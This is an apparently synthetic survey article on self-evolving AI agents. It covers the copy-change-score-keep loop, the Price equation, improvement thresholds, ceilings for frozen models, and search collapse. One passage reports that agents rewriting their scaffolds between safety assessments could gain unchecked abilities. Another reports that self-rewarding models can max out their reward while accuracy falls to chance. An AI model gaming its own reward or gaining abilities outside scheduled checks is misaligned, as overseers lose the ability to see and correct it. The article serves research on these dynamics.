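# When Self-Evolving AI Succeeds or Stalls: Thresholds, Ceilings and the Limits of Open-Ended Evolution

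## The self-evolution loop and what a theory of it must predict

Self-evolving AI systems make changed versions of themselves, test them and build on the ones that score better. Most today start from a large language model, a neural network trained on text, and add software that lets the model run tools, store notes and work through a task in many steps. This software is called a scaffold or harness, and the model and software together are called an agent. A self-evolving coding agent might rewrite its own instructions, try the new ones on a set of programming problems, and keep them if it solves more problems than before. It then repeats the process from the new version. A theory of self-evolution must predict what happens as this loop continues.

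The idea of self-improving machines goes back at least to the late 1940s, when John von Neumann studied machines that build copies of themselves and asked how complex such a machine must be before its offspring can match or exceed it. I. J. Good argued in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Jürgen Schmidhuber formalised the idea as the Gödel machine, a program that may rewrite any part of its own code if it first proves that the rewrite helps. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) describes how builders of language-model agents have replaced proof with tests. Self-Refine and Reflexion, both from 2023, had a model criticise and redo its own answers; later systems such as STOP, Gödel Agent and the Darwin Gödel Machine rewrite their own control code. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026)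 collected 1,250 papers posted since 2024 for *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, and 74% of them date from 2026.

### One turn of the loop

Each turn consists of copying, changing, scoring and keeping. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that agents should manage their own evolution, has a homely example. An agent computes response times from a company's server logs. One day an update renames a field in the logs, and the agent starts to fail. The loop takes a copy of the agent, and a language model that has read the failures writes a change to the copy, say a small adapter for the new format. A set of tests then scores the result. If the changed copy passes, it replaces the old version; if it fails, the old version stays. In the paper's notation,

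$$\pi_{t+1} = \pi_t \oplus (c_t \cdot \Delta_t),$$

where $\pi_t$ is the agent at turn $t$, $\Delta_t$ is the proposed change, and $c_t$ is 1 for "commit" and 0 for "reject".

A changed copy is called a variant, and the procedure that writes the change is the variation operator. The evaluator scores variants, and it can be a test suite, a trained reward model, a human, or the agent's own model. Many loops hold a population of variants, in which case "keeping" means choosing which ones become parents of the next generation. Chen and colleagues put most weight on the evaluator because, inside the loop, "better" means only what the evaluator rewards. They trace the typical failures of self-improvement to this dependence on the evaluator.

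Running the loop can be cheap. *SelfSearch* (2026) reports that setting up and running ten generations took 281 calls to GPT-5.6 Sol and cost $6.52, while a run with DeepSeek V4 Pro took 832 calls and cost $4.03. Neither cost includes testing the finished agents on benchmarks.

### What can change

Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*, write an agent as $\Pi = (\Gamma, \{\psi_i\}, \{C_i\}, \{W_i\})$. Here $\Gamma$ is the architecture, which fixes the flow of control between the agent's parts. Each part $i$ has a model $\psi_i$, a context $C_i$ (its prompt and memory) and a set of tools $W_i$. Self-evolution is then a function

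$$f(\Pi, \tau, r) = \Pi',$$

which takes the agent, a record $\tau$ of what it did and the feedback $r$ it got, and returns a new agent in which any of these components may differ.

Zhang and colleagues sort existing systems by the layer they change. Self-Refine and Reflexion change the prompt and context. SkillRL builds a library of reusable skills. STOP, Gödel Agent and the Darwin Gödel Machine edit scaffold code. GENOME applies evolutionary operators to a small add-on set of weights, the numbers a model learns in training. A model is called frozen when the loop changes only the layers around its weights.

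Changes also differ in how long they last. Chen and colleagues point out that a revised answer disappears when the episode ends and that weight updates made during use last for a session, whereas edits to the scaffold can accumulate indefinitely. Gao and colleagues count only lasting changes as self-evolution, and they require that the changes come from the agent's own experience and that the agent does some exploring on its own initiative. They apply this definition loosely, since few current systems would meet a strict version. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) adds a further category, recursive development, for changes to the procedures that generate, score or admit later changes. Rewriting the code that decides which repairs to try would qualify, but repairing a log parser would not. Recursive development is the most obvious way one gain could make the next one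 easier. The distinction is less clear for coding agents, because an agent that gets better at writing code may also get better at rewriting itself.

### Four outcomes

As the loop repeats, the score can fall (degradation). It can level off, as when gains of 4 points, then 2, then 1 keep halving and never add up to more than 8. It can rise by about the same amount each turn (steady gain). Or each gain can enlarge the next, as in 4, then 5, then 6.25 (self-amplifying gain). Every curve must eventually flatten on a benchmark scored out of 100, so steady and self-amplifying gain need a scale with no maximum. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) builds one from costs. It fixes a set of tasks and a standard of performance, then averages the logarithm of the factor by which each task's cost has fallen, so that halving the cost always adds the same amount.

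Degradation is well documented. Chen and colleagues cite an influential finding by Huang and others that language models largely cannot correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and that trying can make their answers worse. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) examines models that learn from rewards they assign to themselves. When training covers more than a critical number of problems, the model ends up giving the same answer to every problem. Accuracy then falls to chance while the self-assigned reward climbs to its maximum, so the failure looks like success to anyone who tracks only the reward.

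Zhang and colleagues consider levelling off the usual result and note that Self-Refine stops improving after a few iterations. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) constructs cases in which the loop stalls even though real improvements remain, because its rule for accepting changes can't approve any of them. The rule accepts a change only when the gain covers every loss the change might cause on tasks the agent already handles, plus the error in measuring both. Because rewards have a maximum, the available gain shrinks as the agent approaches it, until no change can pass. Given enough test samples, a rule based on evidence of the losses each candidate actually causes can approve the remaining improvements.

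Steady gain is supported more by argument than by evidence. According to a derivation in *Grounded Scaling* (2026), a library of skills accumulates improvements when the evaluator's verdicts are consistent and match the truth often enough; when the evaluator is too poor, the library's quality drifts at random. *Position* conjectures that fixed update rules always plateau, while a capable agent that controls the updates can keep finding improvements as it gets more computing power. On self-amplifying gain, Zhang and colleagues concluded in July 2026 that no deployed system had convincingly improved its own capacity to improve.

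### The Price equation

One turn of the loop acts on the average score in two ways. Some agents leave more offspring than others, and offspring differ from their parents. The Price equation, from evolutionary biology, separates the two exactly. Let agent $i$ have score $z_i$ and leave $w_i$ offspring, and let $\Delta z_i$ be the average score of its offspring minus its own. With bars for averages over the population,

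$$\Delta \bar z = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar w} + \frac{\mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)}{\bar w}.$$

The first term, selection, is positive when agents with higher scores leave more offspring. The second term averages everything else that happens between parent and child, giving more weight to parents with more offspring.

*Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (Frank, 2012) derives the two terms as follows. Let $q_i$ be agent $i$'s share of the population and $q_i' = q_i w_i/\bar w$ the share of the next generation that descends from it. The mean changes by $\sum q_i' z_i' - \sum q_i z_i$, where $z_i'$ is the average score of $i$'s offspring. Adding and subtracting $\sum q_i' z_i$ splits this change into the two terms, $\sum (q_i' - q_i) z_i$ and $\sum q_i'(z_i' - z_i)$.

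In an example population, four agents score 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. The best two leave two offspring each, and the others leave none. Copying errors make each offspring score 0.04 lower than its parent.

| Score $z$ | Offspring $w$ | Score of each offspring |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | – |
| 0.3 | 0 | – |
| 0.4 | 2 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.46 |

The average number of offspring is 1 and the average score is 0.35. The average of $wz$ is $(0.8 + 1.0)/4 = 0.45$, so the covariance is $0.45 - 1 \times 0.35 = 0.10$. Selection adds this 0.10, copying takes away 0.04, and the mean rises by 0.06 to 0.41.

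On the second turn, under the same rules, the population starts at 0.36, 0.36, 0.46 and 0.46. Selection adds only 0.05, so after the copying loss the mean rises by 0.01, and all four agents now score 0.42. On the third turn, it makes no difference which agents reproduce, so the covariance is zero, selection adds nothing, and the copying loss lowers the mean by 0.04. The loop has gone from improvement to decay under the same rules because selection depends on differences in score and removes them.

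A real variation operator would replenish them, because it makes some offspring better and some worse, whereas the example gave every offspring the same loss. But the same edits determine the second term, and careless edits to a working program mostly break it. Choosing good parents helps only to the extent that their offspring resemble them. *The Schema Theorem and Price's Theorem* (Altenberg, 1995) used Price's result to make this assumption explicit for genetic algorithms, which are programs that breed solutions by mutation and recombination. A loop can guard against harmful edits by keeping the parent whenever the child scores worse. In the equation, the surviving parent then counts as its own offspring, with a change of zero.

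The second term is measurable. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) ran populations of 20 agents for 25 rounds. The agents all used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their prompts, which the same model rewrote "with variation" to make new agents. They answered arithmetic questions for simulated money. In the control runs, new agents replaced two randomly chosen ones each round, regardless of earnings. Without selection, the covariance averages zero, so any consistent drift in the population comes from the rewriting.

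The Price equation also applies outside genetics. In *Selection and Covariance*, Price (1970) noted that if a student's chance of passing a course varies with IQ, and IQs don't change, the equation's first term gives the difference in mean IQ between those who enter and those who finish. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (Frank, 2025) extends the equation to methods that adjust a single set of numbers instead of a population, including gradient descent, the standard way of training a model's weights. As the spread of variants shrinks towards a point, the link between score and offspring becomes the slope of the score at that point.

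Critics have called the equation an empty tautology, and Frank, who had himself used the word "tautology", agrees that it is an identity. It is true of every loop, and we can't use it to follow a population through many rounds without further assumptions. In the example above, calculating the second and third turns required a rule for who reproduces and a figure for the copying loss. A theory of self-evolution is in effect a claim about how the equation's two terms change as the loop runs.

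### Three things called a phase transition

According to several theories, the outcome switches at a threshold. This switch is often called a "phase transition", a term from physics. The term covers at least three different things.

One is a parameter value that divides improvement from decay. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) models training in which an imperfect evaluator marks answers right or wrong, and finds that the direction of learning depends on

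$$J = \mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR},$$

the rate at which the evaluator accepts right answers minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. With $J$ above zero, accuracy rises towards 1. With $J$ below zero it falls towards 0, and at exactly zero it only drifts. The Price equation puts the boundary in the same place. Score right answers 1 and wrong ones 0, let $a$ be the share of right answers, and let acceptance stand for offspring; the covariance is then $a(1-a)J$, which has the sign of $J$. (If copying also loses something, $J$ has to clear zero by enough to pay for the loss.) *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) tested the prediction on three families of models, using test suites that let through too many wrong programs but still had $J$ above zero. As predicted, wrong programs did not take over in any of them. The theory also has them dying out, and there the support is weaker: their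 share fell in one family and stayed flat in the other two.

Another is a feedback strength that divides damped from amplified gains. For AI systems that help develop their successors, Burtsev defines a number $\mathcal{R}_{AI}$, analogous to the reproduction number of an epidemic. It compares how much a gain in capability speeds up further research with how much harder further research has become. Roughly, at 0.5 a gain of one unit leads to another half, then a quarter, and so on, for a total of two units. At 1.2 each follow-on gain is larger than the last.

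The remaining sense is a sudden jump in a measured score. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how performance on some tasks stays near random guessing until models reach a certain size, then rises sharply. Researchers disagree about how much of this jump is real. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises the argument by Schaeffer and others (2023) that pass/fail marking makes smooth progress look like a jump. For example, a model that gets each step of a ten-step problem right half the time solves about 0.1% of such problems. At 80% per step it solves 11%, at 90% it solves 35%, and at 98% it solves 82%.

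*Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) found something close to this in 19 models. Scores on its benchmark stayed near zero up to about $2 \cdot 10^{25}$ operations of training computation and then rose sharply. Yet a straight-line fit to the smaller models predicted the larger models' accuracy at every step except the last, which in part of the benchmark was simple division.

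Smooth metrics don't remove every sudden jump in ability. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) cites work by Du and others in which some abilities appear only once a model's training error falls below a tipping point, even under continuous scoring. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) suggests a way to reconcile the two sides, based on experiments with small and partly retrained models. An individual model may either have a skill or lack it, with nothing in between, while the probability that training produces the skill rises gradually with model size.

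These transitions can occur independently. The jumps in that dispute appear when comparing separately trained models, none of which improves itself, so a jump doesn't require a loop. A loop with $J$ above zero improves until accuracy nears 1 and then stops, and nothing in it improves the learning procedure itself. Crossing Burtsev's boundary produces no jump, because the growth rate of a small gain passes smoothly through zero there. A system that has just become self-amplifying looks at first like one making ordinary progress, and a system that isn't self-amplifying can progress very fast with a large budget. Burtsev concludes that the slope of a benchmark curve can't show which kind of system one has. Telling them apart requires estimating, over successive development cycles, how strongly gains feed back and how quickly the research gets harder.

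## Which changes an agent can reach, and the ceiling this sets

A loop whose score has a maximum must eventually slow down, whatever it changes and however good the changes are. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, prove this in a few lines for a coding agent that keeps revising a draft. Let $V(z_t)$ be the quality of the draft after round $t$, on a scale from 0 to 1, and suppose round $t$ raises the expected quality by at least $\eta_t > 0$. When we add up the changes from round 1 to round $T$, all the intermediate values cancel, which leaves

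$$\mathbb{E}[V(z_T)] - V(z_0) \ge \eta_1 + \eta_2 + \dots + \eta_T.$$

Quality can't exceed 1, so the left side is at most $1 - V(z_0)$, the room for improvement at the start. Since the gains are positive and can't sum to more than this, they must shrink towards zero.

The proof gives no timetable. An agent that starts at 0.4 has room for at most 12 gains of 0.05, but these could come in the first 12 rounds or lie scattered over thousands. A long flat stretch can precede a late jump, so a plateau alone doesn't show that the room has run out. (How long a search needs to cross such a stretch is a separate question.)

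### The reachable set

A loop's reachable set is everything it could produce from its current state, and its ceiling is the highest score in that set. The proof also holds with a ceiling $B$ in place of 1, in which case the gains sum to at most $B - V(z_0)$. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues conclude that an agent with a fixed reachable set must level off, and that it can avoid this only if the set grows. Growth alone isn't enough, because the gains can shrink even as the set expands.

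For the escape, they assume that growth of the set keeps raising quality by at least $c > 0$ in every round. After $T$ rounds quality has risen by at least $Tc$, which eventually exceeds any bound. They call this divergence. But their set-up caps quality at 1, so a gain of $c$ can last for at most $(1 - V(z_0))/c$ rounds. Divergence needs a score with no maximum, such as Burtsev's scale of falling costs. They acknowledge that the fixed maximum is the assumption that matters most and that a truly open-ended objective would not have one.

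Without a maximum, a fixed set of edits no longer guarantees levelling off either. Edits build on one another, so a short list can generate endlessly many programs, and the proof doesn't rule out that these keep getting better. A finite ceiling on the scores stops the gains, and a limited set of edits is one possible reason for such a ceiling.

A larger reachable set can raise an agent's ceiling on an ordinary benchmark, say from 0.6 to 0.8, but it can't produce endless gains. This matters most for agents that rewrite their scaffolds while their models stay frozen.

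### A frozen model in a changing scaffold

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues represent such an agent as $S = (W, C)$, with frozen weights $W$ and a scaffold $C$ that it can edit. They assume that rewriting the scaffold can enlarge the reachable set. For example, an agent might write a script that runs tests in isolation, then reuse it in later rounds to check patches it couldn't check before. They also assume that no scaffold the model can build will raise quality above an ultimate ceiling $V^*(W)$, which depends on the weights.

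If both assumptions hold, a frozen model guarantees that the agent eventually levels off, but not that it behaves steadily until then. The paper concludes that an agent that rewrites its scaffold between two safety assessments could gain abilities that nobody checks, because AI companies' safety frameworks mostly schedule new assessments around training.

Neither assumption is proven. Because quality is capped at 1, some ceiling must exist, so the claim is informative only if $V^*(W)$ is well below what a better model could reach. *When Self-Evolving AI Succeeds or Stalls* has no direct way to measure the reachable set, but it cites an experiment by Xue and Yang (2026) that let models design their own improvement process. The self-designed processes beat fixed procedures when the model was strong and lost to them when it was of medium strength, as one would expect if scaffold changes help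 only as far as the model allows.

Running several agents is another way to change the scaffold. Suppose two agents work on the same task, and the best answers they can reach score 0.7 and 0.8. Choosing the better answer yields at most 0.8. In general, the best member of several sets combined is the best member of one of them, so picking the best of $k$ agents reaches

$$\max_i V^*(W, C_i)$$

and no more, though it may get there in fewer rounds. The authors had conjectured that selection could beat the best single agent. They gave this up when a check in Lean, a program for verifying proofs, turned up a counterexample.

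This equality applies to the best score on a single task, not to the share of tasks solved. If one agent can solve tasks 1 to 6 out of ten and another can solve tasks 5 to 10, each alone reaches 60%, but always picking the right answer from the two would reach 100%. The paper's advice to upgrade the model before adding more agents therefore depends on the agents failing at much the same tasks, as the paper's own agents did. On 23 of 55 programming tasks, more than half of its 30 agents failed, so a majority vote would have got those tasks wrong. But these agents all came from one model family and differed only in which of two models and three prompts they used, and in random variation. Agents from different companies might have fewer failures in common.

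### Levelling off in practice

The 55 tasks come from SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of real faults in open-source software. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues gave an agent four rounds to fix each fault. They tested two models, Claude Sonnet and the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, with three kinds of feedback on the previous attempt, and ran each combination five times per task, for 1,650 runs in total. The mean gain in each task's best score so far fell over successive rounds, from 0.097 to 0.036 to 0.033 for Haiku and from 0.156 to 0.068 to 0.029 for Sonnet. At most 2.9% of rounds made the code worse, and most later rounds left it unchanged.

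A ceiling would produce this decline, but so would the mix of tasks in the average. It includes tasks the agent has already solved, which can only add zeros, and the remaining unsolved tasks are the harder ones. The loop also stopped working on each task as soon as it passed, so the effect of further rounds on those tasks is unknown. The kind of feedback made no detectable difference, but testing this properly would have required seven to nine times as many tasks.

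The paper also examines 401 sessions of AI-assisted programming at a software company. In 70% of the sessions with more than one commit (a saved set of changes), the number of lines changed fell from commit to commit. A decline of the same shape appeared in 9,395 sessions by programmers working before AI tools existed. Each human commit was roughly 0.86 times the size of the one before, compared with 0.77 for the AI-assisted sessions. People make large changes first and polish afterwards, so edits can shrink even without a fixed reachable set. Sessions with a stronger model also kept no more of the code they wrote than sessions with a weaker one, although a larger reachable set should have made a difference. However, developers chose the models themselves and may have given the stronger one harder work.

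Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues specify, but have not run, an experiment that could separate these explanations. It would hold the model fixed and build up the scaffold in steps, starting with no tools, then adding the ability to run tests, then code search, then the ability to write and keep tools. Each step would be scored by the share of tasks that the agent solves in at least one of many attempts. If that share rises, the scaffold has brought new solutions within reach, whereas if it stays flat, better scaffolds only help the agent find the same solutions sooner.

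### Mutations that return to the same programs

A loop can also stall far below its ceiling because the variation operator keeps proposing the same few kinds of change. *Mutation Without Variation* (Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky, 2026) studied a language model as a mutation operator without selection, so any trend must come from the operator. The programs steer an agent around a grid, in a small language with commands such as "if", "while" and "turn left". Each chain runs for 300 steps. At each step, the model receives a program and an instruction to change it, and any valid result becomes the next parent.

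They counted distinct programs and distinct structures. To get a program's structure, they replaced every action, direction, sensor test and logical connective with a placeholder, so that turning left instead of right doesn't count as a new structure. They ran 150 chains with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, using 50 wordings of the instruction and three starting programs. In 87% of the chains, the model visited fewer than 20 structures in 300 steps, so over 93% of its mutations led to a structure it had already visited. Many chains ended up alternating between two programs.

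The baseline was the standard mutation of genetic programming, which replaces a random branch of the program with a random new one. It visited about 143 structures per chain, while the typical language-model chain visited about 10. By the same measure, roughly half of the baseline's mutations also returned to a known structure, so some revisiting is normal in such a small language.

The wording of the instruction greatly affected how many structures a model reached. "Generate a program that includes exploratory modifications" led to an average of 140 structures, as many as random mutation, while "Generate a program with a small mutation applied" led to an average of 1.7. The researchers couldn't predict such differences from the text, and similar instructions could produce quite different results. Results also differed between models, though this comparison rests on a single chain per model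 and instruction. In one chain, Claude Sonnet 4 never left its first structure, while GPT-5 Mini with reasoning switched on reached up to 225.

This convergence differs from model collapse, in which a model degrades by training on its own output, because here the weights never change. The experiment does not show how much the convergence harms the search. Random mutation reaches more structures, but most random changes to a working program break it. Selecting for high scores may move the model away from the structures it tends to produce, or it may reinforce that tendency.

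### Principle-level local optima

Ran, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *An Important Bottleneck in LLM Optimizers*, looked for the same narrowing in loops that do select. They distinguish a candidate, meaning one concrete solution, from a principle, meaning the design idea that a family of candidates shares. A loop may go on producing new molecules that all decorate the same central ring structure. Given the history $H_t$ of the run, the next candidate $x$ comes from a mixture over principles $p$:

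$$q(x \mid H_t) = \sum_p q(x \mid p, H_t)\, P(p \mid H_t).$$

In principle-level collapse, the weights $P(p \mid H_t)$ concentrate on a few principles and stop changing, while the candidates within those principles still vary.

Nobody can observe these weights directly, so the authors label the best candidates of each run and compute an effective number of principles,

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \exp\Big(-\sum_p \pi_p \ln \pi_p\Big),$$

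where $\pi_p$ is the share of these candidates that use principle $p$. If 49 of 50 molecules share one core and the last has another, $N_{\text{eff}}$ is about 1.1. A run gives strong support for collapse when this number is low, when progress has almost stopped with at least 30% of the budget left, and when the result is still far from a known reference solution. The distance matters because a search that has found the best answer should narrow.

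They applied the test to three kinds of problem. The molecule task combines five chemical goals. The network tasks involve finding a handful of nodes whose average state tracks that of a whole network. The kernel tasks involve writing fast versions of operations that AI models run on graphics processors.

| Task | Runs | Strong support for collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Molecules | 40 | 23 |
| Network of a residence hall | 25 | 13 |
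| Network of dolphins | 25 | 0 |
| Kernel: GQA attention, decoding | 20 | 5 |
| Kernel: MLA attention, decoding | 20 | 9 |
| Kernel: MLA attention, prefill | 20 | 19 |
| Kernel: mixture of experts | 20 | 15 |
| Kernel: RMSNorm | 25 | 0 |

In the two controls, the dolphin network and RMSNorm, the search narrowed as it did elsewhere, but it had found good solutions. The dolphin network is small enough to check every possible answer, and the methods' average errors came within about 5% of the lowest possible error. The RMSNorm kernels took less than half as long to run as the expert's. Low diversity therefore isn't evidence of failure by itself. The share of collapsed runs also depends on which tasks are included. Ran and colleagues report at least limited support for collapse in 78.3% of 161 runs, excluding these two controls. Including the controls' 50 runs would lower the figure to about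 60%. The choice of cut-offs also affects the result, and reasonable changes to them move the number of collapsed kernel runs between 36 and 55 out of 82.

The kernel experiments point to a likely reason for the narrowing. The first version of a new approach was often slower than the run's best kernel so far, and the loop then gave that approach only a handful of further attempts or none, while approaches that started ahead received dozens. The expert's approach turned up in some runs. Its first version was slower than the current best in 16 of 18 cases, yet in 11 of the 18 it went on to produce the run's fastest kernel. This is a correlation, but it is consistent with the loop neglecting approaches because their first versions are slow.

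### Attempts to free a stuck search

More randomness did not reliably prevent collapse on the molecule task. Ran and colleagues tried a higher sampling temperature (which makes a model's output more random), a share of proposals that ignore existing candidates, web search, two language models working together, and a system called MCCE that also trains one of its models during the search. Of 65 such runs, 35 still showed strong evidence of collapse. The average best score rose from 4.03 to between 4.05 and 4.29, compared with 4.70 for the reference molecule. Only four runs scored above 4.6.

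A hint worked much better for some models. Given after 40% of the budget had gone, it described the design idea behind the reference solutions without giving the solutions. DeepSeek V4 Flash's average best score rose from 4.00 to 4.70, level with the reference, so the model's earlier plateau was not its ceiling. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 3.98 to 4.49, while GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5 didn't improve. Results on the kernels were mixed. Naming a better approach at the start improved 14 of 46 runs and worsened 21, while a general warning against settling too early improved 28 of 48 and worsened 12. Models often adopted the suggested approach but couldn't write a fast version of it. The hints came from people who knew good solutions, so they show what a frozen model can reach with help, whereas a loop on its own would have to find the idea.

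PiEvo, one of the methods in the study, tries to do this by keeping an explicit list of principles and revising them when results differ from its predictions. It also got stuck. A poor direction can produce the poor results PiEvo predicted, and then nothing triggers a revision.

Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *PACEvolve*, trigger the change of course by lack of progress instead. They blame stagnation partly on the record of past attempts that the model reads before each proposal. Most attempts fail, so the record fills up with failures, and the model keeps proposing variations on them. Their system stores general ideas separately from the experiments that test them, summarises long histories, discards weak ideas, and keeps a permanent list of failures so that it won't try them again. It also measures what fraction of the remaining distance to a target $r$ each new best score $s_t$ closes,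 for scores where lower is better:

$$R_t = \frac{s_{t-1} - s_t}{s_{t-1} - r}.$$

If an error falls from 8 to 6 and the target $r$ is 0, $R_t$ is 0.25. When a running average of $R_t$ drops below a threshold, the loop either returns to an earlier state, usually one from near the start, or borrows from a parallel search that has made more progress. Calculating $R_t$ requires a value for $r$, which is easy to choose for an error that can't go below zero but has to be guessed when nobody knows the best attainable score.

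PACEvolve was tested on recovering the equation of an oscillator from data, with ten runs of 1,000 steps for each method. Errors varied so widely that they were compared as base-10 logarithms. PACEvolve averaged −6.11 and the best competing method −5.40, which amounts to about a fifth of the error. When the components were added one by one, managing the history improved the average and the best runs but left the worst ones stuck. Backtracking then improved the worst runs but made the best slightly worse, and borrowing between searches improved the average again. Luck still played a large part, since the ten runs of the full system ended anywhere between −4.73 and −8.24.

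Another remedy is to keep an archive, so that weaker variants remain available as parents. This helps a loop use the variation it gets, however good or bad the individual changes are.

### Whether failure feedback steers the edit

Many self-evolving agents read about one of their failures before they change themselves. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026) tests whether the change then addresses that failure. It uses the public logs of the Darwin Gödel Machine, which edits the code of coding agents while the underlying models stay frozen. The system usually picks the failure at random from those of the parent agent, so if the feedback has no specific effect, the new agent should solve the chosen task about as often as the other tasks its parent failed.

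Of 145 modifications, 12 repaired the failure that had prompted them, roughly in line with the 16.4 expected by chance. The repair rate was 8.3% for the chosen failure and 11.6% for the others, a difference that noise could explain. The test had about an 89% chance of detecting a true advantage of 8 percentage points, so it rules out a large effect but not a small one. The system's design may explain the result. One model reads the failure and is told to write a general proposal, and the agent that carries out the proposal never sees the failure. In one run, three unrelated failures led to the same proposal, which was to let the agent edit a range of lines instead of rewriting whole files.

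An edit that helps with every failure equally would also show no advantage for the chosen failure, so the result doesn't mean that the edits were useless. But on SWE-bench they gained little on average, with a typical edit repairing about 7 tasks out of 58 and breaking about 6. He then simulated the runs with edits whose effects varied but averaged zero, so that only selection could raise the score. The simulated best score had a median of 0.51, and the real system reached 0.50. Without an archive or any selection on score, the simulated figure was 0.24 and the real one 0.23. The covariance term of the Price equation alone could therefore account for the rise. However, he calibrated the simulation on the same runs, so it shows that selection would have been enough but doesn't exclude other causes.

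Feedback did steer the edits in a simpler setting, where a small model, Qwen3-4B, rewrote its own instructions after seeing a failed question and the correct answer. The rewrites fixed the question it had seen 52% of the time, compared with 27% for its other failures. Yet accuracy fell by 19 points on average, because the rewrites fixed about 10 answers and broke about 44. Much of the drop came from changes to a line about answer length and format, and about half of the drop disappeared under more lenient scoring. When wrong rules had been planted in the instructions beforehand, so that many failures shared one cause, the rewrites raised accuracy by 5 points.

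A second study, with a plan fixed in advance and separate test questions, prevented the editor from changing the answer format. Showing the editor the actual failure instead of a similar one raised the repair rate by 20 points for Qwen3-4B and by 7 points for Phi-4-mini, though the latter difference was not significant. The study also tested two safeguards: confining each edit to one part of the instructions, and rejecting edits that lowered the score on a separate set of questions. Together, they raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy by 2.5 points over plain rewriting but made no detectable difference for Phi-4-mini.

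Even this advantage vanished over eight steps. He compared loops that rewrote everything, loops that edited one part, and GEPA, an established method for improving prompts. Starting from instructions with a planted error, all three gained between 13 and 15 points by removing the error. Starting from clean instructions, none changed average accuracy by as much as one point. The experiment can't show whether the clean instructions had nothing left to repair or had faults that none of the three methods found.

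## How long evolutionary search takes

An improvement can lie within a loop's reachable set and still take impractically long to find. The search time depends heavily on whether the score rises along the way. Suppose the solution is one particular string of 100 bits. A simple algorithm copies its current string, flips each bit of the copy with probability 1/100, and replaces the current string with the copy unless the copy scores worse. Runtime analysis, a branch of computer science, is used to calculate how many trials such a search needs.

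On a landscape known as OneMax, the score is the number of correct bits. When $k$ of $n$ bits are wrong, the chance that a trial corrects one of them and leaves the rest alone is

$$k \cdot \frac{1}{n}\Big(1-\frac{1}{n}\Big)^{n-1} \ge \frac{k}{en},$$

so the next gain takes at most $en/k$ trials on average. Adding up these waits gives about $e\,n\ln n$, or 1,250 trials for 100 bits. The last few bits take most of the time. By the same sum, a string with 50 wrong bits needs about 1,220 trials, and one with only 10 wrong bits still needs about 800.

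Now suppose that only the full solution scores and every other string gets zero. A string with 99 correct bits scores the same as one with none, so the algorithm has nothing to guide it and needs on the order of $2^{100}$ trials, or about $10^{30}$. At a billion trials a second, this would take about 40 trillion years, even though the reachable set and the best string are the same as before. A similar difference exists for a coding agent between a test suite that counts passed tests and a single test that only a finished program can pass.

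The OneMax calculation is a case of the fitness-level method, which Fackeldey and Schütte (2026), in *Closed-Loop Generative Selection*, extend to loops whose generator learns as it goes. Number the possible scores from lowest to highest, and let $q_k$ be the smallest chance, over all states at level $k$, that one proposal beats that level. With $M$ proposals per round, the expected number of rounds $\tau$ satisfies

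$$\mathbb{E}[\tau] \le \sum_k \frac{1}{1-(1-q_k)^M}.$$

The loop eventually succeeds if it never discards its best candidate and every possible candidate has at least some minimum probability $\alpha$ of being proposed. But these conditions alone allow the search to take about $1/\alpha$ proposals, which is at least the number of possible candidates because the probabilities can't sum to more than 1. A proof of convergence may therefore not guarantee a faster search than random guessing.

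### What a score can teach

Leslie Valiant's theory of evolvability (2009) concerns which functions evolution can learn in feasible time. *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (2020) defines an evolutionary algorithm as a set of possible organisms and a random mutation procedure. Each organism is a function $r$ that answers 1 or −1 to every situation $x$, and an unknown ideal function $f$ gives the right answers. Performance is the average agreement between them,

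$$\mathrm{Perf}_f(r) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}[f(x)\,r(x)],$$

where $D$ is the distribution of situations. A perfect organism scores 1 and a guessing one scores 0. In each generation the algorithm estimates the performance of some mutants and moves to a better one, or to an equally good one if none is better. A class of functions is evolvable if, for every ideal function in it, performance very probably reaches $1-\varepsilon$ while the numbers of generations, mutants and samples grow only polynomially in the problem size and $1/\varepsilon$.

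Vitaly Feldman proved in 2008 that

$$C \text{ is evolvable over } D \iff C \text{ is CSQ-learnable over } D.$$

A correlational statistical query (CSQ) learner chooses a function $g$ and receives an estimate of $\mathbb{E}[f(x)g(x)]$, where $f$ is the target function, but never sees an individual example. *Robust Learning under Strong Noise via SQs* (2020) gives the two directions of the equivalence between CSQ learning and evolvability as separate theorems. A CSQ learner can easily simulate an evolutionary algorithm, because measuring performance is itself a correlational query. For the other direction, Feldman turns any efficient CSQ learner into an evolutionary algorithm.

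Parity functions show how much this restriction limits evolution. A parity function picks out some of 100 bits and answers 1 if an even number of them are on, and −1 otherwise. There are $2^{100}$ such functions, and on uniformly random inputs any two different ones have zero correlation. The squared correlations between any one organism and all the parities therefore sum to at most 1, so an organism can have a correlation of 0.01 or more with at most 10,000 of them. This means a test that finds no correlation rules out at most 10,000 of the $2^{100}$ possibilities. A learner that sees labelled examples can treat each one as a linear equation and solve for the hidden subset after little more than 100 examples. *Evolution and Computational Learning Theory* (2013) shows that everything evolvable can also be learned from examples, but parity functions can be learned this way without being evolvable.

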